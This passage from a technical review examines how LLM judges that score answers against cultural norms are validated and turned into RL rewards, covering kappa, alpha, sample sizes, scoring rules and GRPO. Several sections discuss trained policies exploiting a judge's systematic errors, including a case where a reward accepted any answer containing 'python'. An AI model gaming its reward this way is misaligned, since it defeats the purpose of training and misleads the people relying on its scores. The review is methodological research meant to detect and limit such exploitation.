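Alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some skipped some responses. It can treat every mismatch as equally bad or, like weighted kappa, weight mismatches by the distance between the labels. For the table of 101 responses, alpha is 0.71 when the labels are treated as unordered categories and 0.75 when they are treated as the numbers +1, 0 and −1.

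Alpha allows for missing labels, which is useful when annotators' assignments only partly overlap, as in Arif and colleagues' study. The study's 45 responses with only one human label would add nothing to alpha, because they have no second label to compare with the first. They can still help measure how well the judge agrees with people.

### What counts as a good kappa

Papers often describe kappa values in words. The most popular scale comes from Landis and Koch, who call values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent names for the kappas in their multiple sclerosis example, where a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans reviewed the same patient records. The neurologists agreed on the diagnosis for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients,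 giving kappas of 0.21 and 0.30.

Landis and Koch describe their divisions as "clearly arbitrary", but they are widely used. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, found that most of the studies it covered used them to interpret kappa.

Other scales label the same kappa values differently. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, applies both the Landis and Koch scale and a stricter one by McHugh. A kappa of 0.71 is substantial on the Landis and Koch scale but moderate on McHugh's, and 0.44 is moderate on the first but weak on the second. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review, AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable, so an AC1 of 0.88 can't be called almost perfect on a scale made for kappa.

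*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of course notes, points out that how high kappa should be depends on what the labels are for. A kappa of 0.71 might be enough to compare two policies' average scores over thousands of responses, because many random mistakes would cancel out. In training, however, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes, and kappa doesn't distinguish these from random ones.

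### How many responses to label

A kappa from 101 responses is only an estimate, since another 101 would give a somewhat different value. A simple formula for the standard error, which *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials* uses to compare hearing tests for infants, is

SE = √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *n* is the number of responses. For the table, this is √(0.812 × 0.188 / 101) / 0.643 = 0.060. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.12, so the kappa of 0.71 comes with a range from 0.59 to 0.83. In Landis and Koch's words, that is anything from moderate to almost perfect.

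The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it requires four times as many responses. With the same label frequencies and agreement, a margin of 0.05 requires *n* = (1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.812 × 0.188 / 0.643², or about 570 responses.

The numbers that matter most for a reward are even less certain, because they depend on fewer responses. The judge's 80% recall on "contradict" comes from 25 responses, and its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The judge made opposite-label errors on 5 of 101 responses, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

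Skewed labels make the problem worse. *SalamahBench*'s kappa of 0.42 for varieties of Arabic comes from 1,440 responses, yet its interval runs from 0.23 to 0.59. The annotators disagreed on only 27 responses, and nearly all the rest were in Modern Standard Arabic. AC1 on the same labels had a much narrower interval, 0.973 to 0.988, but it provides little information about agreement on the rare varieties.

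The simple formula also assumes that the responses are independent, which is often false. A policy may write eight answers to the same question, and a judge that misreads the norm may get all eight wrong. Suppose people label 576 responses, eight for each of 72 questions, and the correlation between errors on the same question is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as large, so the 576 responses are as informative as about 186 independent ones, and the margin is about 0.09 instead of 0.05. Labelling one answer to each of 576 questions would be a much better use of the annotators' time.

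The usual solution for data that already have this structure is to bootstrap by question:

1. Draw as many questions as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every labelled response to each question drawn and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the kappas. The rest give the 95% interval.

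The bootstrap should draw whole questions, since drawing single responses would treat eight answers to one question as eight separate pieces of evidence. If many questions share a norm statement, it may be better to draw norm statements, since a badly worded one can cause errors across all its questions. Bootstrapping also works for weighted kappa, recall and Fleiss' kappa. It is especially helpful for Fleiss' kappa because Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that the commonly used variance formula isn't valid for confidence intervals.

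SpecEval's 60 responses also shared questions, since three models answered each one. If its true agreement matched the skewed example above (90% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.44), the simple formula would give a margin of about ±0.42 before accounting for the shared questions. The differences between its human and model kappas are much smaller than that.

### Comparing the judge with people

A judge's kappa is easier to interpret next to the kappa that people reach with one another. If two careful annotators reach only 0.60, it makes little sense to demand 0.80 from the judge. But the comparison has to be fair, because the judge's kappa depends on which human labels are used. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, had four people sort responses into three classes. On the 38 complete responses, their average kappa with one another was 0.63. The judge's kappa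 was 0.70 with their majority label and 0.93 with the labels they all agreed on.

The judge's kappa of 0.70, against 0.63 for the people, doesn't prove that the judge is better. A majority label is easier to match than one person's label, because voting removes some individual mistakes. Suppose two labels are equally common and every annotator is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with each other at a kappa of 0.49, but an annotator agrees with the majority of three others at 0.61. A judge exactly as good as the people would show the same increase. The 0.93 makes the judge look even better because it leaves out every response that people found hard.

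Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the comparison fair by giving the judge and each person the same target. Their test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 responses, and it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each response, check whether the judge or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. Ties are possible.
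3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the annotator, allowing it to fall short by a margin ε because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice can decide the result. If the judge does better than one annotator on 12 of 100 responses, does worse on 15 and ties on 73, it trails by 0.03. With an ε of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.01, and the judge would normally win despite being slightly worse than the person it replaces. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.09 and the judge doesn't win.

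On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Success also varied within datasets, and every model passed when judging the colour of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. A norm judge could likewise be good enough for etiquette but not for religion, so testing topics separately makes sense where there are enough labels.

A practical drawback of the test is that the same people have to label all the responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each response, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than 10% of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. If the human alpha is 0.90, it may fall by only 0.01. The test repeats this check on resampled responses to allow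 for uncertainty.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). When each model could use whichever of up to five prompting techniques worked best, they passed in 95 cases (47%), though trying several techniques also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. About 100 responses were often enough. On a set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

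Neither test can make up for bad human labels. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass Omar and colleagues' test once the human alpha fell below 0.1, because the human labels were nearly random too. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before testing a replacement. The people in SpecEval had an average kappa of just 0.07 with one another, so its finding that the model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other is weak support for the judges.

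Passing the test is also weak evidence that a judge agrees with annotators in the minority. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did. Developers can check whether a judge works for both groups by running the test separately for each, which requires at least three labels per response from each group. For CultureRL's nine countries, 100 responses per country with three local annotators each would take 2,700 human labels.

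## What published validations found, and what they left unchecked

Zhao and colleagues' own check of CultureRL's judge was much smaller. It used only their 101 answers from the untrained Qwen model, labelled against the Chinese norm statements. GPT-4o-mini's label matched the human label for 82 answers (81.19%). Its macro F1 was 79.56%, and its kappa was 0.71 (70.74 on a scale of 100). Because there were so few responses, the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from about 0.59 to 0.83.

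### One country and one untrained model

The paper doesn't print the full table of labels, but the reported agreement and kappa are enough to estimate how common each label was. An agreement of 81.19% gives a kappa of 0.71 only if chance agreement is about 0.36. Three equally common labels would give 0.33, so the labels were fairly balanced. If the judge used each label about as often as the people did, every label covered between roughly 21% and 46% of the answers.

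That helps the validation, because the sample probably contained 20 or more contradictions. But contradictions may have been this common only because the annotators used all 62 statements, while the judge gets about eight in training.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the longer list makes a worse reward. When they rewarded the policy against all of a country's statements, the Iraqi model's match with the survey fell from 86.35 to 82.84 and the Turkish model's from 79.98 to 78.50, while the American model's barely changed. The paper doesn't say whether GPT-4o-mini saw all 62 statements during the validation. If it saw only one cluster, some of its 19 mismatches may not be mistakes, because the annotators could have found a conflict with a statement the judge never received.

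It is also unclear how many of the 19 were opposite-label errors, and the published averages can't narrow the number down much.

The published paper reports neither the number of annotators nor their agreement with one another, so readers cannot compare the 0.71 with the agreement between humans.

The choice of country matters because the judge may do worse elsewhere. The paper classes China as high-resource, meaning models have plenty of data about it, and Iraq and Bangladesh as low-resource. Training one model per country raised the average survey score from 71.68 to 81.41 in the low-resource group and from 73.07 to 78.04 in the high-resource group. The larger gain therefore came in countries for which the paper reports no check of the judge.

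None of the 101 answers came from a trained policy. In the paper's case studies, CultureRL's answers are typically shorter and more decisive than those of a model that learned from examples. Decisive answers may be easier to label. But training also favours answers that this judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, so its accuracy on the 101 answers may overstate its accuracy on a trained policy's answers.

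One test of the finished policy also relied on a model judge. GPT-4o compared CultureRL's open-ended answers with those of the model trained on examples, using all of the country's norm statements, and the paper reports no human check of GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same developer and may make similar errors. If both count a description of a norm as support for it, the test would reward the same mistake as the training did.

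The validation is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini's labels are far better than chance on a small untrained model's answers about Chinese norms. Readers have to assume GPT-4o-mini works equally well as a judge for the other eight countries and for the later stages of training.

### Judges that are stricter than people

Arif and colleagues report almost the same kappas for two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B. They compared each judge with 105 human annotations of 65 responses, after reducing the three labels to "aligned" and "not aligned". Gemma agreed with 85.7% of the annotations (kappa 0.72) and Qwen with 86.7% (kappa 0.73). The published percentages correspond to these counts for Gemma:

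| Human annotation | Gemma: aligned | Gemma: not aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| Not aligned | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| Total | 51 | 54 | 105 |

Gemma was stricter than the human raters in 13 of their 15 disagreements. People rated 59.0% of the responses as aligned, compared with 48.6% for Gemma and 49.5% for Qwen.

Suppose Gemma's label were the reward, with 1 for aligned answers and 0 for the rest. The policy would rarely get a reward for a bad answer, because Gemma accepted only 2 of the 43 answers that people rejected. But Gemma also rejected 13 of the 62 answers that people accepted, about one in five. Training compares answers to the same question, so whenever Gemma accepted one good answer and rejected another, training would make the rejected one less likely.

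The policy would then learn whatever distinguishes the accepted answers, which is probably how firmly they recommend the custom. Many of the answers these judges called partially aligned left out the expected behaviour or presented it as optional. A policy trained on such labels might learn to write "Visit your parents every weekend" even where people would have been happy with "Most families visit at weekends, so try to go when you can." Nobody has tested this with these judges, but it would be easy to check by having people rate how blunt the policy's answers are before and after training.

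Arif and colleagues call their alignment rates conservative because the judges are strict. That is fair for the overall rates, but the strictness could distort comparisons between conditions. If the judges are strict mainly about hedged answers, they will lower scores most in conditions where models hedge a lot, such as when the model is given only the country. This would exaggerate the gap between that condition and one where the model is also given the norm. The validation sample is too small to test this, with 65 responses across three models and eight conditions, or fewer than three per combination on average.

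Using two judges doesn't solve the problem either. The two agreed on 94.4% of all responses (kappa 0.88) and are much closer to each other than to people. Averaging their scores can cancel mistakes that only one of them makes, but both are too strict by about the same amount.

The interval is wide here too. If all 105 annotations were independent, the margin for kappa would be about ±0.13. But three people labelled 20 of the responses, and if they always agreed, the extra labels would add no information and the margin would be nearly ±0.20. Each judge matched the majority label on 18 of these 20 responses, for a kappa of 0.80. The study doesn't report how well the three people agreed on these labels.

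Merging "partially aligned" with "misaligned" also hides errors that would matter for a three-way reward. Neither judge called a response aligned when a person had called it misaligned, but the published results don't show how often the judges called an aligned response misaligned.

A judge can also be too strict even when its scores correlate closely with people's. In NormGenesis, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators rate dialogues from 1 to 5 on criteria such as naturalness and fit with social norms. Their ratings correlated at 0.928 for Korean and 0.945 for Chinese. But in dialogues where someone breaks a norm and then makes amends, people gave the Chinese dialogues an average of 4.50 for fit with norms, while GPT-4o gave them 3.53. For Korean, the averages were 4.38 and 3.82. A correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can stay high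 when one rater is consistently harsher. A high correlation is also easier to get when some of the dialogues are written to break norms, because both raters will mark those down.

GPT-4o often gave higher scores than people for naturalness and consistency, so it wasn't always harsher. The human averages may also be rough. Hong and colleagues sampled 100 dialogues of each type, yet all 36 published human averages are multiples of 0.125. Averages of eight ratings would fit that pattern, but averages of hundreds almost certainly wouldn't unless someone rounded them.

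### Checking the model that taught the reward model

In *CRISP*, two annotators independently scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, with the norm in front of them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.700 between the two people and 0.732 between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored the training data.

The paper doesn't report whether GPT was compared with the average of the two human scores. If it was, GPT had an easier target, as a judge does with a majority label, and this may be why it looks slightly better than a person. The rank correlation was 0.713 between the two people and 0.750 between people and GPT. If the annotators' errors were independent, a third person as good as the other two would have a correlation of about 0.77 with their average, so GPT would be slightly worse than a person. With 100 responses, none of these differences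 means much.

More importantly, people checked GPT, which ranked the training pairs, rather than CRISP-RM itself, so the evidence about CRISP-RM is indirect.

GPT's errors and CRISP-RM's errors can add up. Suppose GPT ranks pairs of answers the same way as people 85% of the time, and CRISP-RM agrees with GPT 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, CRISP-RM agrees with people on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of pairs. The actual figure could be higher if CRISP-RM averaged out GPT's random errors, or lower if it had biases of its own.

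Agreement on scores also doesn't guarantee agreement on which of two answers is better. An alpha of 0.732 could mostly reflect agreement on which answers are terrible and which are excellent. Many of CRISP-RM's training pairs may be closer, such as an answer scored 4 (right, with a limited practical defect) against one scored 5 (fully appropriate). Having people choose between two answers to the same question, then comparing their choices with CRISP-RM's, would test what the reward model learned.

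The data covers 19 cultures, so the two annotators must have scored many responses about cultures other than their own. This is acceptable for judging whether a response follows a written norm, since they had the norm to guide them. But their scores are little evidence of whether people in Ukraine or Vietnam would find the response appropriate.

### The rule for settling disputes

The most thorough of these validations covers professional ethics rather than national culture. In TenetBench, Anichkov and colleagues fixed the judge model and its prompt before collecting any human labels, so they couldn't tune the judge to match those labels. Three specialists then labelled 1,860 answers, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. For 1,200 answers to 279 improper requests, the judge agreed with the final labels on whether the answer violated the relevant clause with a kappa of 0.839.

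The researchers' target of 0.80 for the judge on this question was for Gwet's AC1, on which the judge scored 0.915. AC1 between pairs of the three specialists was 0.731, 0.807 and 0.840, and all three agreed on only 75% of the answers. The judge's AC1 is higher partly because it was compared with adjudicated labels, which are less noisy than one person's.

The remaining 660 answers were to harmless requests, and they show how much an adjudicator can matter. An answer to a harmless request can still break a clause, and the share that people found in violation depends on how their labels are combined:

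| Who decides | Answers in violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The final label, after adjudication | 90 of 660 | 13.6% |
| A majority of the specialists, with the adjudicator breaking ties | 125 of 660 | 18.9% |
| The model judge | 81 of 660 | 12.3% |

The judge seems about as strict as people when compared with the adjudicated labels, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.243). Compared with the majority labels, it flags 44 fewer answers than those labels do. The same test would give a p-value of at most about 0.003 for that difference, however much the two sets of flagged answers overlap, although it treats answers to the same request as independent. Whether the judge seems accurate or too lenient therefore depends on one adjudicator's decisions. Those decisions may well have been right, but readers need both comparisons to see this.

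Some of the agreement may also come from two notes that the judge and the specialists both saw, one on the ethical tension in the situation and one on how the clause could be broken. When the researchers removed these notes from the judge's prompt, it withdrew about 13% of its violation verdicts in a set of 300. Because the specialists also had the notes, comparing their labels with the judge's can't show how much the notes influenced both. A norm judge could have the same problem if its prompt included a note on how a response might go wrong.

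TenetBench shows that a prompted judge can come close to specialists' labels when the rule is written down and the annotators know the field. CultureRL's survey norms are vaguer. A clause on what a notary must keep confidential is easier to apply than the opinion that work should always come first, so a judge applying survey norms probably won't reach TenetBench's 0.839.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

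The table includes two results from NormAd, where Rao and colleagues had people judge whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. NormAd's kappa and alpha values measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Study | What people labelled | Whose labels are compared | Possible labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 101 responses | judge and people | 3 | kappa 0.71 |
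| Arif and colleagues | 65 responses | each of two judges and people | 2, after merging | kappa 0.72 and 0.73 |
| *CRISP* | 100 responses | two people | scores from 1 to 5 | alpha 0.700 |
| *CRISP* | the same 100 responses | GPT-5.6 Sol and people | scores from 1 to 5 | alpha 0.732 |
| Anichkov and colleagues | 1,200 answers to improper requests | judge and adjudicated label | 4 | kappa 0.839 |
| Anichkov and colleagues | 660 answers to harmless requests | judge and adjudicated label | 4 | kappa 0.663 |
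| Hong and colleagues | Korean dialogues | four people | rating scale | alpha 0.81 |
| Hong and colleagues | Chinese dialogues | two people | rating scale | alpha 0.72 |
| Rao and colleagues | 480 stories, with the rule | two people | 3 | kappa 0.95 |
| Rao and colleagues | 36 stories, with only a value and the country | three people per country | 3 | alpha 0.45 |

Half of the rows don't involve a model judge. NormGenesis's 0.81 and 0.72 measure how well Korean and Chinese annotators, respectively, agreed among themselves when rating dialogues, so they aren't evidence that a model judge is reliable. They also aren't evidence that Koreans agree more about norms than Chinese people do, because the two groups rated different dialogues and one group had only two members.

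In the NormAd rows, annotators agreed more when they had more specific information. Two people given a concrete rule reached a kappa of 0.95. When annotators had only an abstract value and the country, alpha averaged 0.45, though that test covered only 12 stories for each of three countries. A judge that reached 0.70 would look poor compared with the first figure but excellent compared with the second. The choice of measure also matters, since the same labels that gave an average alpha of 0.45 gave an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.63.

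The number of labels also affects the agreement rate. In the last section's invented table of 101 responses, the judge agreed with the person on 81% of the three-way labels. Merging "contradict" and "unrelated" would raise this to 86% without changing any judgments, while kappa would rise only from 0.71 to 0.72. The number of labels could therefore explain the whole gap between CultureRL's 81% and Arif and colleagues' 86%.

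The prevalence effect can also explain why TenetBench's judge had a lower kappa on harmless requests (0.663) than on improper ones (0.839). Violations were rare on the harmless requests, and AC1 was nearly the same for both (0.916 and 0.915).

These judges can be ranked fairly only if they score the same responses against the same norms and are compared with the same human labels. *CultureForest* did this for C-Verifier and three prompted models, but it reports raw accuracy, which can't be converted into kappa without the label frequencies.

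### A minimum validation report

Liang and colleagues checked a GPT-5.5 judge against human labels for ScopeBench, their benchmark of universal and country-specific norms. They drew 200 statement-response pairs, spread across error types and model families. Two trained annotators labelled every pair without seeing the judge's output or the benchmark's own labels, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators' guidelines mirrored the models' prompts.

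For a judge whose labels will train another model, readers should be able to find at least the following:

1. **The inputs.** The report should include the judge's exact prompt and the norm statements that it and the annotators saw. These should match what the judge gets in training. For CultureRL, that means one cluster of statements, not all 62.
2. **The responses.** Some should come from the policy before training and some from the policy after training, with separate results for each. A fall in agreement between the two would be an early sign that the policy is exploiting the judge.
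3. **The annotators.** Readers need to know how many there were, which countries they know well, and whether they could see the judge's labels.
4. **Agreement between people.** This should cover the same responses and use the same measure as the judge's result, and it should come from the labels before any discussion.
5. **The rule for disputes.** If an adjudicator decides, the report should also give the result for a simple majority.
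6. **The full table of labels.** With three labels this takes only nine numbers, and anyone can use them to calculate kappa, the recall for each label and the number of opposite-label errors.
7. **Results by country.** Each should have an interval that allows for several responses to the same question. An average over nine countries could hide one where the judge fails.
8. **The order of work.** The researchers should say whether they changed the judge after seeing the human labels. If they did, they need new labels for the final test.

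None of the published validations in the table meets all of these demands. CultureRL's validation could meet the sixth using labels the researchers already have. The other demands would take more work. Three annotators in each of the nine countries would produce 2,700 labels in total. At two minutes per label, that would take 90 hours, plus the time to settle disputes.

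## Turning labels into a training reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, but a judge may return labels or probabilities for several norm statements, so a scoring rule combines them into the reward. The choice of rule matters a lot when an answer follows some norms and breaks others.

### Two scoring rules

CultureRL's rule works in order:

1. If the answer contradicts any of the norm statements, the reward is −1.
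2. If it contradicts none and supports at least one, the reward is +1.
3. If it does neither, the reward is 0.

*CultureForest* has a rule for grading finished models that could also serve as a reward. For a strict norm, the score is

*p*(support) − 0.5 × *p*(unrelated) − *p*(contradict)

If a norm is flexible, meaning people may sometimes break it, the rule halves this score. It then averages the scores for the question's three norms. The table shows this calculation for an invented answer.

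| Norm | *p*(support) | *p*(unrelated) | *p*(contradict) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Flexible | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.125 |
| Flexible | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.35 |

The average is about 0.06, which the benchmark rescales to about 9 on a scale from −100 to 100. CultureRL's rule gives the same answer −1, the worst possible reward, because the most likely label for the last norm is "contradict".

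The two rules disagree because under CultureRL's rule, failing any one norm is enough to fail the whole response. Using probabilities makes little difference here. With only the most likely labels, *CultureForest*'s rule would give 0.08 instead of 0.06. If CultureRL's rule drew each label at random from the judge's probabilities, its average reward would still be −0.53.

A veto makes sense for some norms, since good table manners don't make up for serving pork to a Muslim guest. It makes less sense for a survey opinion that nearly half the country rejects, but CultureRL applies it there too. Averaging is too lenient on strict norms. An answer that breaks the strict norm and follows both flexible ones scores 0, while an answer unrelated to all three scores −0.33. Training would therefore reward advice to serve the pork with a proper greeting more than advice that avoids the subject. Using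 a veto for strict norms and an average for the rest would avoid both problems, but it would depend heavily on the strictness labels, which language models produced.

The penalty for unrelated answers affects when a policy scores better by guessing than by evading. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of recommending the right greeting and otherwise recommends an offensive one. For a strict norm, its average score for guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An evasive answer scores 0 under CultureRL, which is better than guessing, but −0.5 under *CultureForest*, which is worse. In general, guessing scores better when the chance of being right is above 50% under CultureRL's rule and above 25% under *CultureForest*'s. Some penalty for evasion is reasonable, since many models avoid committing to an answer, but 25% is a low threshold for advice that someone may act on.

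*CultureForest* tests 25 combinations of the two constants, each from 0.1 to 0.9. The ranking of models stayed the same, and the rankings of countries correlated at 0.80 or higher. The paper uses 0.5 for both constants because that setting agreed best with the others. This stability is a good reason to trust the rankings, but a policy trained on this reward would adapt to the constants. It would gain by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeded 45% with a penalty of 0.1, or 5% with a penalty of 0.9.

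The penalty also wouldn't suit CultureRL's longer lists. *CultureForest* picks three norms that fit the scene, but most of the eight or so statements in a CultureRL cluster may have little to do with the question. If all eight were strict norms, a good answer that supported one and was unrelated to the other seven would score (1 − 7 × 0.5) / 8 = −0.31. The policy could raise its score by bringing up the other seven topics.

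### How errors add up

A veto makes the judge's mistakes more expensive. Suppose the judge wrongly finds a contradiction between a good answer and a norm statement 3% of the time. With eight statements and independent errors, the chance of at least one false contradiction is

1 − 0.97⁸ = 22%

so more than a fifth of good answers would get −1. If the errors always struck the same answers, the figure would be only 3%.

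The same thing happens with false support, because a single supported norm is enough for +1. Suppose an answer is unrelated to all eight statements, and the judge wrongly labels each one "support" 3% of the time and "contradict" 3% of the time. The answer then gets the correct reward of 0 in only 61% of cases, −1 in 22% and +1 in 17%.

One mistake affects the reward less under an average than under a veto. Changing the label on one of eight strict norms from "support" to "contradict" lowers the average by 0.25, while the veto lowers the reward from +1 to −1.

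CultureRL's judge gives one label for the whole list, so the results don't show its error rate per statement. But the calculation is a reason to keep lists short and to test a judge on lists as long as those it will be given in training.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both CultureRL and *CRISP* train their policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as Lambert notes, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO turns each reward *r* into an advantage:

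*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. Suppose a group of eight has five rewards of +1, two of 0 and one of −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are:

| Label | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
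| Support | 5 | +1 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Contradict | 1 | −1 | −2.12 |

An unrelated answer gets a reward of 0, but training still makes it less likely when most of the group scored higher. In a group of contradicting answers, the same answer would have a positive advantage.

A word or word fragment is called a token, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO changes token probabilities by maximising, on average,

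min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making the token more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective any further, which prevents large changes to the policy. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

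If all eight rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal about the norms. This becomes common as the policy improves. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of getting +1, all eight answers get +1 in 43% of groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes some distinctions that the scoring rule was meant to make. If seven answers get +1, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65 whether it gets −1 or 0. So when a group contains supporting answers and only one of the other two labels, the advantages are the same whether that label is "unrelated" or "contradict". Halving every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages either, so the half weight for flexible norms matters only when a question also has a strict norm.

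Lambert notes that this division gives extra weight to questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This is a problem when the judge makes mistakes. If eight good answers each had a 22% chance of a false contradiction, 86% of such groups would contain at least one. A lone false contradiction gets the −2.65, so a policy that has already learned the norm may get most of its feedback from the judge's mistakes.

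### How much error can training absorb?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. For a reward that is either right or wrong, random errors shrink the learning signal by a factor

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

If a judge rejected 22% of good answers and accepted 5% of bad ones, *J* would be 0.73. The factor is exact only without the division by the standard deviation, but learning should still go in the right direction as long as *J* is positive.

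*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to CultureRL's setting. It used Qwen2.5-3B, groups of eight and a deliberately unreliable checker, but for Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the trained model solved 20.8% of the problems with a perfect checker. When *J* was 0.3, it solved 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances. These losses are fairly mild for such a bad checker. Other models are less robust. In another study in the review, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only four points on a mathematics test at 40%.

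The harm from errors also depends on whether they affect single answers or a whole group at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on programming problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and reversed results at random at a rate of 10%. The best score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.900 to 0.864 when they reversed all the results for single answers, and to 0.891 when they reversed the results for a whole group. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage but keeps its size, so over many groups the average advantage is still 80% of its correct value. Errors on single answers also change how the answers in a group compare with one another. Most of these settings had only a few training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

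A bad norm statement would mislead the judge in the same direction every time, and the policy would learn the wrong norm. The harmless kind of error also affects the whole group, but Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up.

They also replaced the tests with model judges, which is closer to what CultureRL does. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Real judges make systematic mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit some of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the reward wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward.

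### Which norms apply to a question

CultureRL drops questions that are more than 0.6 away from every norm cluster. For the rest, it gives the judge only the nearest cluster, but a question can belong to several. "Should my sister give up her job to look after our father?" concerns work, gender roles and family duty. If its distances to those three clusters were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the judge would receive only the first, and would not penalize an answer that contradicted a norm in either of the others.

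Zhao and colleagues compared this method with giving the judge either all 62 of the country's statements or the five closest to the question. Each cell lists the results in the order one cluster / all 62 / closest five.

| Country | Survey match (higher is better) | VSM13 distance (lower is better) | Content moderation F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 86.35 / 82.84 / 72.34 | 62.24 / 77.16 / 155.03 | 49.34 / 43.92 / 46.37 |
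| Turkey | 79.98 / 78.50 / 77.88 | 111.25 / 129.52 / 233.35 | 57.37 / 50.61 / 54.23 |
| United States | 76.72 / 76.63 / 75.75 | 131.40 / 173.25 / 132.97 | 40.98 / 38.61 / 39.53 |

VSM13 is a questionnaire based on the work of social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The distance measures how far the model's scores on six cultural dimensions are from the country's published scores. Content moderation covers tasks such as recognising hate speech in the country's language.

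Using one cluster was best in all nine comparisons, although the American survey results are too close to mean much. Using the closest five statements worked surprisingly badly for Iraq, where the VSM13 distance was nearly twice the untrained model's 81.93. Zhao and colleagues suggest that picking statements separately for each question gives too little coverage or stability.

If the judge had an independent 3% chance of wrongly finding a contradiction with each of the 62 statements, it would penalise 85% of good answers. That would make the training signal very weak, yet the Iraqi model trained with all 62 statements improved from 70.80 to 82.84 on the survey. The judge's errors are therefore probably rarer than that or overlap a great deal. The judge may also ignore most of the statements when it reads all 62 at once.

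### CultureRL's results

The survey measure compares a model's spread of answers with the country's. The table compares CultureRL with supervised training, where the model learns from example answers to the questions. "One" means a separate model for each country, and "all" means a single model trained on all nine.

| Country | Untrained | Supervised, one | CultureRL, one | Supervised, all | CultureRL, all |
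|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 74.86 | 77.95 | 78.14 | 80.66 | 83.65 |
| Bangladesh | 69.61 | 74.84 | 81.20 | 78.07 | 81.53 |
| Brazil | 73.24 | 77.91 | 77.40 | 79.47 | 83.58 |
| China | 70.26 | 72.61 | 77.07 | 76.65 | 80.59 |
| Germany | 75.27 | 76.43 | 80.52 | 80.74 | 84.57 |
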